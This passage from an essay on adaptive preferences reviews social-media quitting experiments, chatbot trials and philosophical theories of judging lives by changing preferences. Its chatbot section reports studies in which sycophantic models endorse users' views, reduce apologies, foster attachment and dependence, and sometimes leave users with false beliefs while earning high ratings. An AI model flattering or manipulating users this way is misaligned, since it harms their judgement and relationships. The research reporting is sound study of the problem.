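| Everyone is on | −$24 | −$6 |
| The student is off, the others are on | −$79 | −$53 |

The last row follows from the one above it. Students who are on TikTok with everyone else are already $24 below zero, and they want another $55 to quit while everyone else stays.

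Each student is better off staying on TikTok whatever the others do. If the others stay, leaving lowers a student's welfare from −$24 to −$79, and if the others leave, staying gains the student $39. So everyone stays, although they would all prefer to leave together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap. Sunstein compares it to a party that you would attend but hope the host will cancel.

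The top row is surprising, since a social platform ought to be worth less when one's friends aren't on it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy having what others lack. Another reason may be that only students at the same university would leave, so TikTok would still be full of videos from everywhere else. The figures are also less exact than they look, because they combine the amounts students would accept with the amounts they would pay.

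Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with maps apps to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or thought other people spent too long on their phones. Students valued maps apps less when everyone would lose them, but they still wanted a substantial payment to give them up. When asked to explain in their own words why they still used TikTok or Instagram, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

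Some students may have doubted that the joint deactivation would happen. Instagram users put the chance at about 45 per cent on average. But those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it, so doubt probably made the estimates too small. It is harder to tell how far the results apply to other people. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and people who would never consider leaving presumably did not take part.

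Sunstein goes further than the evidence when he concludes that many users would be happier if they could all agree to leave, and that they know it. Bursztyn and colleagues measured what students would pay for, not how happy they were, and Sunstein argues elsewhere in the chapter that the two can differ. More than half of the Instagram users wouldn't pay to have everyone leave. Sunstein also writes that students' answers flip if others give up the platform too, but they still wanted $39 to leave TikTok in that case, and were willing to pay only when the choice covered everyone at once.

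A trap of this kind can arise without any change in people's preferences. The students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok are active users, and they are judging by their current preferences, so a company can't dismiss them as outsiders who don't appreciate the product. Their daily use also doesn't prove that they benefit from TikTok's existence, since someone in a trap would use it just as much.

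But the students were judging a month without TikTok that they could only imagine. Healthy people badly misjudged life on dialysis, and students might also be wrong about how dull or lively a campus without TikTok would be. If TikTok were gone for years instead of four weeks, they would also develop new tastes. They might enjoy whatever replaced it and be glad it was gone, though some users might be equally glad if it had stayed.

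### The designs side by side

The 2018 trial is the only one below in which people valued the same future weeks twice, before and after a period without the platform.

| Design | Baseline | For whom | Over what period | What it reveals about changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | The user after quitting alone | US users who would leave for less than $102 | Four weeks, with some later follow-up | The price of further weeks fell by about 14 per cent, but learning or a fading influence of the $102 offer could explain this |
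| Leaving Facebook or Instagram, 2020 | The user after quitting alone, mostly for other apps | US users who would leave for $25 a week | Five weeks more than the comparison group | Nothing, since the outcome was mood |
| Opening a Facebook account, Greece | The same person still without an account | Young people who had not joined | Six months | Nothing, since the outcome was participation |
| Facebook's arrival at US colleges | A student on a campus without Facebook | College students | 2004 and 2005 | Nothing directly, since the outcome was mental health |
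| Pricing a lone exit from TikTok or Instagram, 2023 | Quitting alone, as the user imagines it | US students willing to consider leaving | Four weeks | Nothing, since students judged by their present preferences |
| Pricing a joint exit from TikTok or Instagram, 2023 | Participants at the university all quitting together, as the user imagines it | US students willing to consider leaving | Four weeks | Nothing about change, but many users already prefer the platform's absence |

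## Experiments with conversational AI

The Facebook experiments took a product away from people or introduced it to them. Most longer trials of chatbots give nearly everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves. They compare Hanna's app with a differently designed one, so they provide less evidence about the never-user.

### Five studies of a flattering chatbot

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* with 3,075 American adults in early 2026. The chatbots all used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different instructions. A sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, and a neutral version set out several perspectives without taking sides. The last two studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's views.

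In Study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much various kinds of support, either from someone close or from an AI system, would matter to them. In Study 2, another 391 people discussed such a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they got. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much higher they rated the sycophantic chatbot than the neutral one |
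|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (recognition of one's strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and advice | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The sycophantic chatbot was therefore strongest at the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family.

In Study 3, 592 people discussed a situation with one of the two chatbots, then said how they expected a talk about it with a friend, relative or partner to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand than those who had used the other one (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26).

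Study 4 lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Three groups had twelve conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. The topics came from a list of situations in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these situations because uncritical agreement could do harm in them, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

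Most people would still rather take a personal problem to someone close than to a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

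Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The groups did not differ detectably in how much time participants spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or intellectual humility.

In Study 5, a separate study, 500 people had only three short exchanges with each version of the chatbot, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice. Since these people hadn't spent three weeks with it, no single study shows the same people becoming less satisfied with their friends and choosing the sycophantic chatbot anyway.

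### A neutral chatbot is not the same as no chatbot

The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 doesn't show that using a chatbot made anyone less satisfied than they would have been without one. If people with no chatbot would have averaged 5.40, both chatbots raised satisfaction, and the sycophantic one raised it less. If they would have averaged 5.60, the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction and the sycophantic one lowered it. If they would have averaged 5.80, both lowered it.

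Ibrahim and colleagues don't report which it was, and their trial probably can't show it, because the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, while social satisfaction was apparently among the questions the other groups answered in between. *New study*, an account of the trial in the newsletter technosapiens, reported that people "in the AI condition" ended up less satisfied with their human interactions, but didn't mention that the comparison was with another AI.

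For general well-being, the trial does compare chatbot users with people who had no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small positive effect of having a chatbot, which they call suggestive, and no difference between the sycophantic chatbot and the others.

### A raised standard or a real loss

Suppose Hanna used to rate her talks with her sister 6 out of 7, but rates them 5 after a few weeks of talking to an AI character that always takes her side. Her sister may listen as well as ever, but Hanna may now expect more. Or the talks may be worse because Hanna has already told the character everything and has little left to say. Both could also be true, and the rating alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

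Ibrahim and colleagues favour the first explanation, that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises people's expectations of human relationships. Participants saw other people as much as before. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap between how well understood they felt by the chatbot and by other people accounted for 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers also tested whether the chatbot made people think worse of their friends. In an additional study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than discussing it with the neutral chatbot did.

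This evidence doesn't rule out a real loss. Hanna could spend just as many evenings with her sister but enjoy them less because they had become duller. People were randomly assigned a chatbot, but the width of their gap wasn't randomized, and worse conversations with friends would both narrow the gap and lower satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice than the others did, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on that advice. Those who did may have had more difficult evenings with friends.

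Researchers could test the two explanations by adapting the method of anchoring vignettes and having participants rate the same recorded conversation between friends before and after the three weeks. A lower second rating would suggest that their standards had risen, though it could also be a response shift. Researchers could also ask the participants' friends whether their real conversations had changed.

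A raised standard isn't always bad for the person who has it. A woman whose husband has ridiculed her for years may have stopped expecting anything better, as the widow in Bengal may have stopped expecting good health. If a chatbot listens to her and she then rates her marriage lower, she may be seeing it more clearly. But a sycophantic chatbot would support her husband just as readily. And if it teaches people to expect a friend who is always available and never disagrees, no actual friend can meet that standard. A hedonist would count Hanna worse off as soon as she enjoyed her sister's company less. On an objective list theory, she would have lost nothing as long as the friendship was as good as before, but she might lose something if she stopped phoning her sister.

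### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A chatbot can also change how much people want chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it acted to build a relationship, for example by joking, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user. They did this by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that produces such behaviour, then adding or subtracting a set amount of it while the model was running. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

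In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Averaged over the month, this sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

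At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot only once, and Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind among them a month later.

This is unusually direct evidence of an induced preference. Participants were assigned versions at random, so the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference in later demand. As with the falling price of Facebook, though, learning could explain part of the difference. People who have tried a friendly chatbot know better what they would be getting, and the friendly versions were still slightly more engaging at the end. But participants can't have learned that the chatbot improved their lives in general, at least by the trial's measures. The effects of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding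 versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference in loneliness and social connection.

The pattern also differed between individuals. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45 per cent as coming to want and like it more. Each person's trend rests on few measurements, so chance will have put some people in the wrong class, and the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Among people who also had emotional conversations instead of political ones, the figure was one in 11.

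The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the others, although this advantage shrank over the month. A moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, and people liked the most intense version less.

Emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after emotional conversations than after political ones, but the emotional conversations may not have done harm. People who had talked about politics for a month were in better emotional health than people who had talked to the chatbot once, while those who had talked about their feelings were about the same as the one-time users. The comparison with one-time users is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to trials.

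Using a relationship-seeking version also moved people 14 points towards regarding the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI systems are really conscious. This complicates the question of whether Hanna has someone to confide in, because if she says her character is a friend, the app may have changed what she counts as a friend.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

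On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants largely chose how long to talk, so someone might have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a bad month. The survey of Character.AI users has the same problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered research questions, which were about the assigned voices and topics.

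Those assignments had small, mixed effects. Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people using text for the same length of time, although the advantage faded with heavier use. Matching people on time may distort this result, because the voices made people talk longer. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the British trial, by contrast, emotional conversations increased reliance, but they were compared with conversations about politics.

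Other evidence does little to settle whether chatbots make people lonelier. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had fewer social contacts, but they may have turned to a companion chatbot because they already had few. Another randomised trial of sustained use, by Luettgau and colleagues, also found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being (cited in Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

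### High ratings for conversations that mislead

People may rate a conversation highly even though it has made their judgement worse. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. In experiments on conflicts between people, sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more inclined to use the model again.

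According to The Decoder, participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones. An apology isn't always due, so this doesn't prove that the sycophantic group was wrong. But the replies were assigned at random, so about as many people in each group should have had something to apologise for. Either the sycophantic replies led some people to withhold apologies they owed, or the non-sycophantic replies led some to apologise when they didn't need to.

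Participants don't seem to have rated the sycophantic replies lower for this. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes research in which people consistently rated such replies as better and more trustworthy. Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. The experiments didn't test whether this happens, but something similar happens to Hanna when she gets out of practice with strangers.

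Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI model to look for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or with value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. The risk of false beliefs was the most common kind, and severe cases of it made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

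The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. But ratings were well below average when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and it had gone badly, and some of these users said things like "it wasn't me".

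One explanation is that people rate a harmful conversation badly once they notice the harm, and someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy hasn't noticed any. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers often relied on a user's regret to tell that a message had gone against their values, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows what the same users would have thought of a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may simply want to defer to someone else's judgement.

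Still, these ratings show that satisfaction can mislead without any change in preferences. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him may want the truth as much as ever, and thank the chatbot because he thinks he has found it. Unlike Hanna's view of choirs, his opinion of the conversation could change with better information.

### After the first month

None of these randomised trials lasted longer than four weeks. The Character.AI survey ran longer but had no comparison group of non-users. No study has yet randomly assigned people to use or not use a chatbot for several years, so nobody knows whether the effects on friendship and demand grow, level off or disappear. The trials also don't show whether people who lose the chatbot stop wanting one after a few months, which matters for Hanna because her score for quitting depends on how long she would miss her character.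 All three long trials used models first released in 2024, so newer chatbots may have larger or smaller effects.

The participants were also adults, with an average age of 40 in the ChatGPT trial. Nearly all of them would have learned what to expect from a friend before they could talk to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 per cent of American teenagers used AI chatbots for personal support. A girl who has confided in a chatbot since she was eleven may never have had a lower standard for friends that the chatbot could raise. If researchers asked her to rate her friends every year, her answers might not change, even if she would have been happier with the same friends had she grown up without the chatbot.

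To detect such an effect, researchers would need similar children who grew up without chatbots. Randomly assigning children to grow up with or without them is hardly feasible. Researchers could compare places where chatbots arrived at different times, as others did with Facebook's arrival at American colleges, but only while some places still don't have them.

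## Comparing two lives when each is judged by different preferences

Even with a complete and accurate record of both of Hanna's lives, researchers would have to decide which preferences to compare them by. Economists have long known about this difficulty, and Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) is devoted to it. Judging an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences is straightforward only if the economy doesn't change those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table being measured.

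One solution is to deny that Hanna's preferences have changed. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that everyone has the same fixed preferences. If so, Hanna and the never-user might both want to feel understood but have learned different ways of getting there, and we could judge both lives by one standard. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that fundamental preferences do sometimes change. For example, someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child may now prefer tax accountancy without having learned anything new about firefighting.

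If Hanna's fundamental preferences have changed, there are at least three sets to choose from: the user's, the never-user's, and those she had on arrival (P-0). She was hoping to make friends but was unsure about choirs, so suppose she would have scored life U, with the app, at 5 and life N, without it, at 6. The other scores are the same as before.

| Standard of judgement | Life U | Life N | U minus N |
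|---|---|---|---|
| P-0, her preferences on arrival | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| P-U, the user's preferences | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| P-N, the never-user's preferences | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Each life by its own preferences | 8 | 7 | +1 |

### The preferences she started with

Hanna formed her preferences P-0 before the app could influence her, so nobody can accuse the company of tampering with them. They are also the only preferences she has when she decides whether to install the app. Judged by P-0, life N is better by 1.

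People often have to live with a choice after their preferences have changed. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a man called Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. If only his present preferences counted, he should pay. Pettigrew faces a similar problem, having struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, and has watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. It would be odd to judge his life as a father only by the preferences he had before becoming one.

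Derek Parfit's would-be poet raises the same question about the past. He had always wanted to be a poet, then changed his mind. If his old desire still counts, and counts for more the longer he had it, he may have good reason to write poems he no longer wants to write. Most people would say he can ignore the old desire. Richard Hare gives the example of a boy who wanted to be a train driver, and hardly anyone thinks the boy's wish obliges him to try to become one as an adult.

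Other past desires are harder to dismiss. Some desires apply only while the person still has them. Someone who wants to go swimming on Saturday usually doesn't want to go if she wakes up that day not feeling like it. But a young poet may want to keep writing even if he stops caring about poetry, because he has seen that happen to other people and dreads it. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes the most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy her past, present and future desires, so past desires count for at least something. If Hanna moved to the city determined not to become someone who stays in every evening, that wish seems to count against life U even after she has lost it. A vague wish to meet people seems to count for much less.

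It is also unclear how early a set of preferences to start from. P-0 is what Hanna wanted on the day she arrived. At fifteen she may have thought choirs were for old people, and the date of the move doesn't make her opinions on that day more authoritative than those she held ten years earlier.

### The preferences she ends up with

Hanna will end up with either P-U or P-N, depending on which life she chooses, and each favours the life that produces it. So she can't use her later preferences to decide between the two lives, even though those are the preferences she will have when she lives with the results.

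Governments have this problem on a larger scale. In *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) imagine a planner designing a new urban district that has to work without fossil fuels. She could build it around electric cars or around trams, cycling and walking. Transport research suggests that people's surroundings shape how they like to travel, and that people who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars keep their habits and tend to own fewer cars. Residents may therefore come to prefer the kind of transport the district was built for, and a survey thirty years later could support whichever plan she had chosen. Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that substantive measures of welfare, such as subjective well-being, would be a better guide than satisfied preferences, although they have reservations about those measures too.

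Other choices lead to regret whichever option a person takes. In Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), a person knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has had a novel in her head for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had. Cheragh therefore cannot follow a rule that tells people to do what they will later prefer to have done.

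The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Before the change, the person might do better to develop other preferences. After it, getting what she now wants can be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted. A friend of Hanna's could therefore advise her against the app in her first week and, a year later, see nothing wrong with her spending Thursday evening with her character. The friend hasn't changed her mind, because her earlier advice was about starting to use the app and her later view is about continuing.

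This explains how sensible people can seem to contradict themselves about such cases. It is less helpful to someone who needs a single verdict, such as a regulator deciding whether the app should be sold to both newcomers to the city and long-time users.

### Each life by its own preferences

Bykvist supports the own-standard comparison. On Bykvist's view, a person considering marriage should ask how much she would favour married life while married and single life while single, then choose the life she would favour more. Unlike the rule about later preferences, this comparison can give her an answer even though she will have regrets either way.

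Pettigrew's example of Aneri makes the own-standard comparison look less attractive. She can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for the council. She now values conformity a little more than directing her own work, and the conservation job suits her well. Police work would frustrate her as she is, but she expects the training to make her value conformity more, because people's values tend to adjust to their jobs. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. By the own-standard comparison, she should therefore join the police, even if the thought of becoming that sort of person appals her. Someone who always chose by this comparison would look for the version of herself who was easiest to satisfy.

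A second problem is that the own-standard comparison can favour a life that the person would rank lower whichever life she led. Bykvist himself has warned of incoherence if desires determine what is good for a person and preferences determine what is better for her. To see how this can happen, suppose a life is good for Hanna if she scores it above 5 while leading it, and bad if she scores it below 5.

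| Standard of judgement | Life U | Life N |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 6 | 8 |
| The never-user's preferences | 2 | 4 |

The user and the never-user agree that life N is better. Yet the user scores her own life 6 and the never-user scores hers 4, so by the own-standard comparison life U is good for Hanna, life N is bad for her, and she is better off with the app. This happens because the app has made her rate everything more highly, including the life she is missing. A defender of the own-standard comparison must therefore say that Hanna is better off in life U, although she would prefer life N in either case. A hedonist might accept this if the scores reflected how pleasant the two lives are, but it is much harder to accept for someone who started from the view that a person's preferences determine what is better for her.

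### Reaching one life from the other by small improvements

Von Weizsäcker instead asks whether a person could get from one life to the other through a series of changes, each of which she prefers at the time. This avoids comparing the strength of two people's preferences, or of one person's preferences before and after a change. He works with baskets of goods rather than whole lives, and writes ρ(x) for the preferences a person settles into if she keeps consuming basket x. His theory uses three definitions.

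Preferences are adaptive if, whenever someone used to x prefers y, she would still prefer y to x once she was used to y. In symbols, if y ≻<sub>ρ(x)</sub> x, then y ≻<sub>ρ(y)</sub> x. The same must hold when "prefers" is replaced by "likes at least as much". For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there.

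An improvement sequence is a series of baskets x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub> in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it at the time of the change, so that x<sub>t+1</sub> ≻<sub>ρ(x<sub>t</sub>)</sub> x<sub>t</sub>. She has time to get used to each basket before she moves to the next.

Such a sequence is circular if it leads back to the basket it started from.

Von Weizsäcker's definition of adaptive preferences covers any tendency to favour what one is used to. Unlike Elster's, it requires neither a missing option nor a hidden cause, and even someone whose tastes never change meets it. Elster introduced the idea as an objection to judging welfare by preferences, whereas von Weizsäcker thinks adaptive preferences make it possible to keep doing so.

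His first theorem is that if preferences are adaptive and meet some technical conditions, no improvement sequence is circular. The second is a converse. Suppose that no improvement sequence is circular, and that what a person ends up consuming on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a function V that assigns every basket a number, such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. V looks like an ordinary measure of utility, but it doesn't change with what the person is used to, so it can serve as the fixed standard that economists seemed to have lost.

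Von Weizsäcker mentions that the Prussian kings had to go to some trouble to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but that the subjects then came to prefer them. An invented villager, with tastes similar to those in one of von Weizsäcker's own examples, shows how the theorems work. He can eat one of three diets:

| Diet | Bread (kg a month) | Potatoes (kg a month) | Bread × potatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
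| A | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 84 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 128 |

He judges a new diet by dividing the amount of bread he is used to by the amount on offer, doing the same for potatoes, and adding the two results. A lower total is better because it means giving up less of what he is used to or getting more. His current diet always totals 1 + 1 = 2, so he accepts a new diet if its total is below 2.

When he is used to A, diet C comes to 16/8 + 4/16 = 2.25, and he refuses it. When he is used to C, diet A comes to 8/16 + 16/4 = 4.5, and he refuses that too. He therefore prefers whichever diet he is used to, just as Hanna prefers life U while living it and would have preferred life N if she had lived that instead.

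But he can get from A to C by way of B. When he is used to A, diet B comes to 16/12 + 4/7, or about 1.90, so he accepts it. When he is used to B, diet C comes to 12/8 + 7/16, or about 1.94, so he accepts that too. No series of such changes can take him back to A. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every change he accepts must increase the amount of bread multiplied by the amount of potatoes. That product is V in this example. It rises from 64 to 84 to 128, and it would have to fall for him to return to A.

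V only ranks the diets. The fact that 128 is twice 64 doesn't mean that the villager is twice as well off.

### What the two theorems leave open

The table of Hanna's scores doesn't show whether an improvement sequence leads from life N to life U, from life U to life N, or in neither direction. That depends on how she would feel about the lives in between. Perhaps Hanna the never-user would enjoy ten minutes with a character on the tram home from choir. Once she was used to that, she might prefer to miss one rehearsal a month, and then two. If she preferred each step when she took it, there would be an improvement sequence from life N to life U. Or perhaps Hanna the user would happily go to one concert, then to one rehearsal, and eventually give up the app.

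If the first route exists and the second doesn't, life U ranks above life N on V, but that doesn't settle whether life U is better for Hanna. Von Weizsäcker answers that question with what he calls the Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying put, even though they know their preferences will change along the way, provided they don't expect to end up back where they started. He considers this a weak assumption that everyday life supports, and acknowledges that it is the only point at which he compares different preferences with each other.

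The axiom is plausible for the villager, because he ends up with more food, but it isn't obviously true for Hanna. At the start she would score life U 3 points below life N, and if someone showed her the whole route in advance, she might refuse the first ten minutes on the tram. A designer who wanted to lead people somewhere they wouldn't choose to go would look for such a route. Von Weizsäcker considers it a virtue of markets that companies can launch products most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they are used to them. Some products are surely like that, but Hanna approves of her app too. Elizabeth Harman's puzzle about when being glad afterwards shows that a choice was good applies both to those products and to the app.

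The technical conditions also matter. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with only three baskets, in which a person's preferences depend on the one she is used to:

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences are adaptive, since someone who prefers B to A when used to A still does when used to B, and the same holds for the other changes. But following them takes her from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, even though each step is an improvement. To rule out such cycles, von Weizsäcker assumes among other things that preferences vary continuously and that people always prefer more of everything. Both assumptions are reasonable for kilos of bread but less reasonable for whole lives, where a person either has a child or doesn't, and where more choir practice and more chatting can't both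 fit into the same evening.

The second theorem also requires that people with the same budget end up in the same place, whatever their initial tastes. Hanna and the never-user have the same income and live in the same city, and either could install the app or delete it. But if each has settled into her own way of life and no small change appeals to her, where she ends up depends on where she started. Von Weizsäcker recognises that this can happen, and says that a person is then very likely to settle for something better than any close alternative but not the best available. His theorems don't rank two such outcomes, so they don't settle whether life U or life N is better.

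Not all preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. Bykvist's reluctant bride prefers marriage when single and single life when married, so marrying and then divorcing is a circular improvement sequence. Von Weizsäcker argues that habit is much more common than such reversals, and cites economic research finding that people tend to buy more of what they have bought before. He adds, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), that institutions couldn't be stable or legitimate unless preferences were adaptive. Even if he is right about people in general, a particular change of taste may not work this way. Many of the British adults in the month-long chatbot trial came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

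### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes counting the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves together, as if the selves were members of a committee that has to make one decision. Burri (2022) explains in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that each self scores every outcome, and the committee's score is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that add up to one. For each option, the person multiplies the committee's score for each possible outcome by how likely she now thinks that outcome is, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. If she knows exactly what each option would lead to, her choice depends only on the scores and the weights.

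The simplest version gives each set of preferences a fixed weight and applies the same weights to both lives. Leaving P-0 aside for the moment, give P-U a weight of w and P-N the rest, 1 − w:

- Life U scores 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w.
- Life N scores 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w.
- The difference, U minus N, is 8w − 3.

Life U is therefore better if w is greater than 0.375. With equal weights, it is better by 1. Someone who thinks the app corrupted Hanna might set w at 0.2, in which case Hanna is worse off with the app by 1.4.

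This calculation gives the never-user a say about life U, although she doesn't exist if Hanna leads that life. She isn't one of the user's past, present or future selves. If only the selves who exist in a given life can score it, the newly arrived Hanna and the user score life U, while the newly arrived Hanna and the never-user score life N. Suppose the newly arrived Hanna has a weight of v in both cases:

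- Life U scores 5v + 8(1 − v) = 8 − 3v.
- Life N scores 6v + 7(1 − v) = 7 − v.
- The difference, U minus N, is 1 − 2v.

Life U now comes out ahead if v is less than a half. When v is 0, this is the same as Bykvist's own-standard comparison, and when v is 1, both lives are judged by the preferences Hanna started with. The never-user's 4 for life U and the user's 3 for life N no longer affect the result. People therefore have to settle which selves get a weight before they argue about the weights. A critic who objects to the app because the never-user would have found Hanna's evenings sad is relying on a score that this version leaves out.

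Pettigrew thinks that rationality hardly restricts the weights, but that some are more reasonable than others. He recommends giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present self, for example because they share more of its memories and values. This guards against alienation and stops people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Aneri could use this recommendation to justify not joining the police. He also thinks that people should give some weight to a past self's values if they are now rightly benefiting from that self's sacrifices. If Hanna went without holidays in her twenties to pay for singing lessons, and can enjoy music because of them, she may owe some weight to the values she had then.

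Under weighting by closeness, the more a product changes its users, the less credit it gets for pleasing them afterwards. Suppose a year with the app would change Hanna more than a year in the choir. When she decides, the user is then further from her than the never-user is, and so gets less weight. If the newly arrived Hanna has a weight of 0.6 in scoring life U and 0.2 in scoring life N, life U scores 6.2 and life N scores 6.8. With a weight of 0.4 in both cases, life U would score 0.2 higher than life N. Giving the user less weight is welcome if the product is manipulative, but the rule would discount a music student's love of string quartets for the same reason. The verdict may also be different a year later, because by then the user is the present self and has the most weight.

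Burri's main objection uses the example of Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement for his pension scheme to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He would like to sign, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew advises favouring the closer self, so Fernando should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give more weight to whichever self has the morally better preferences.

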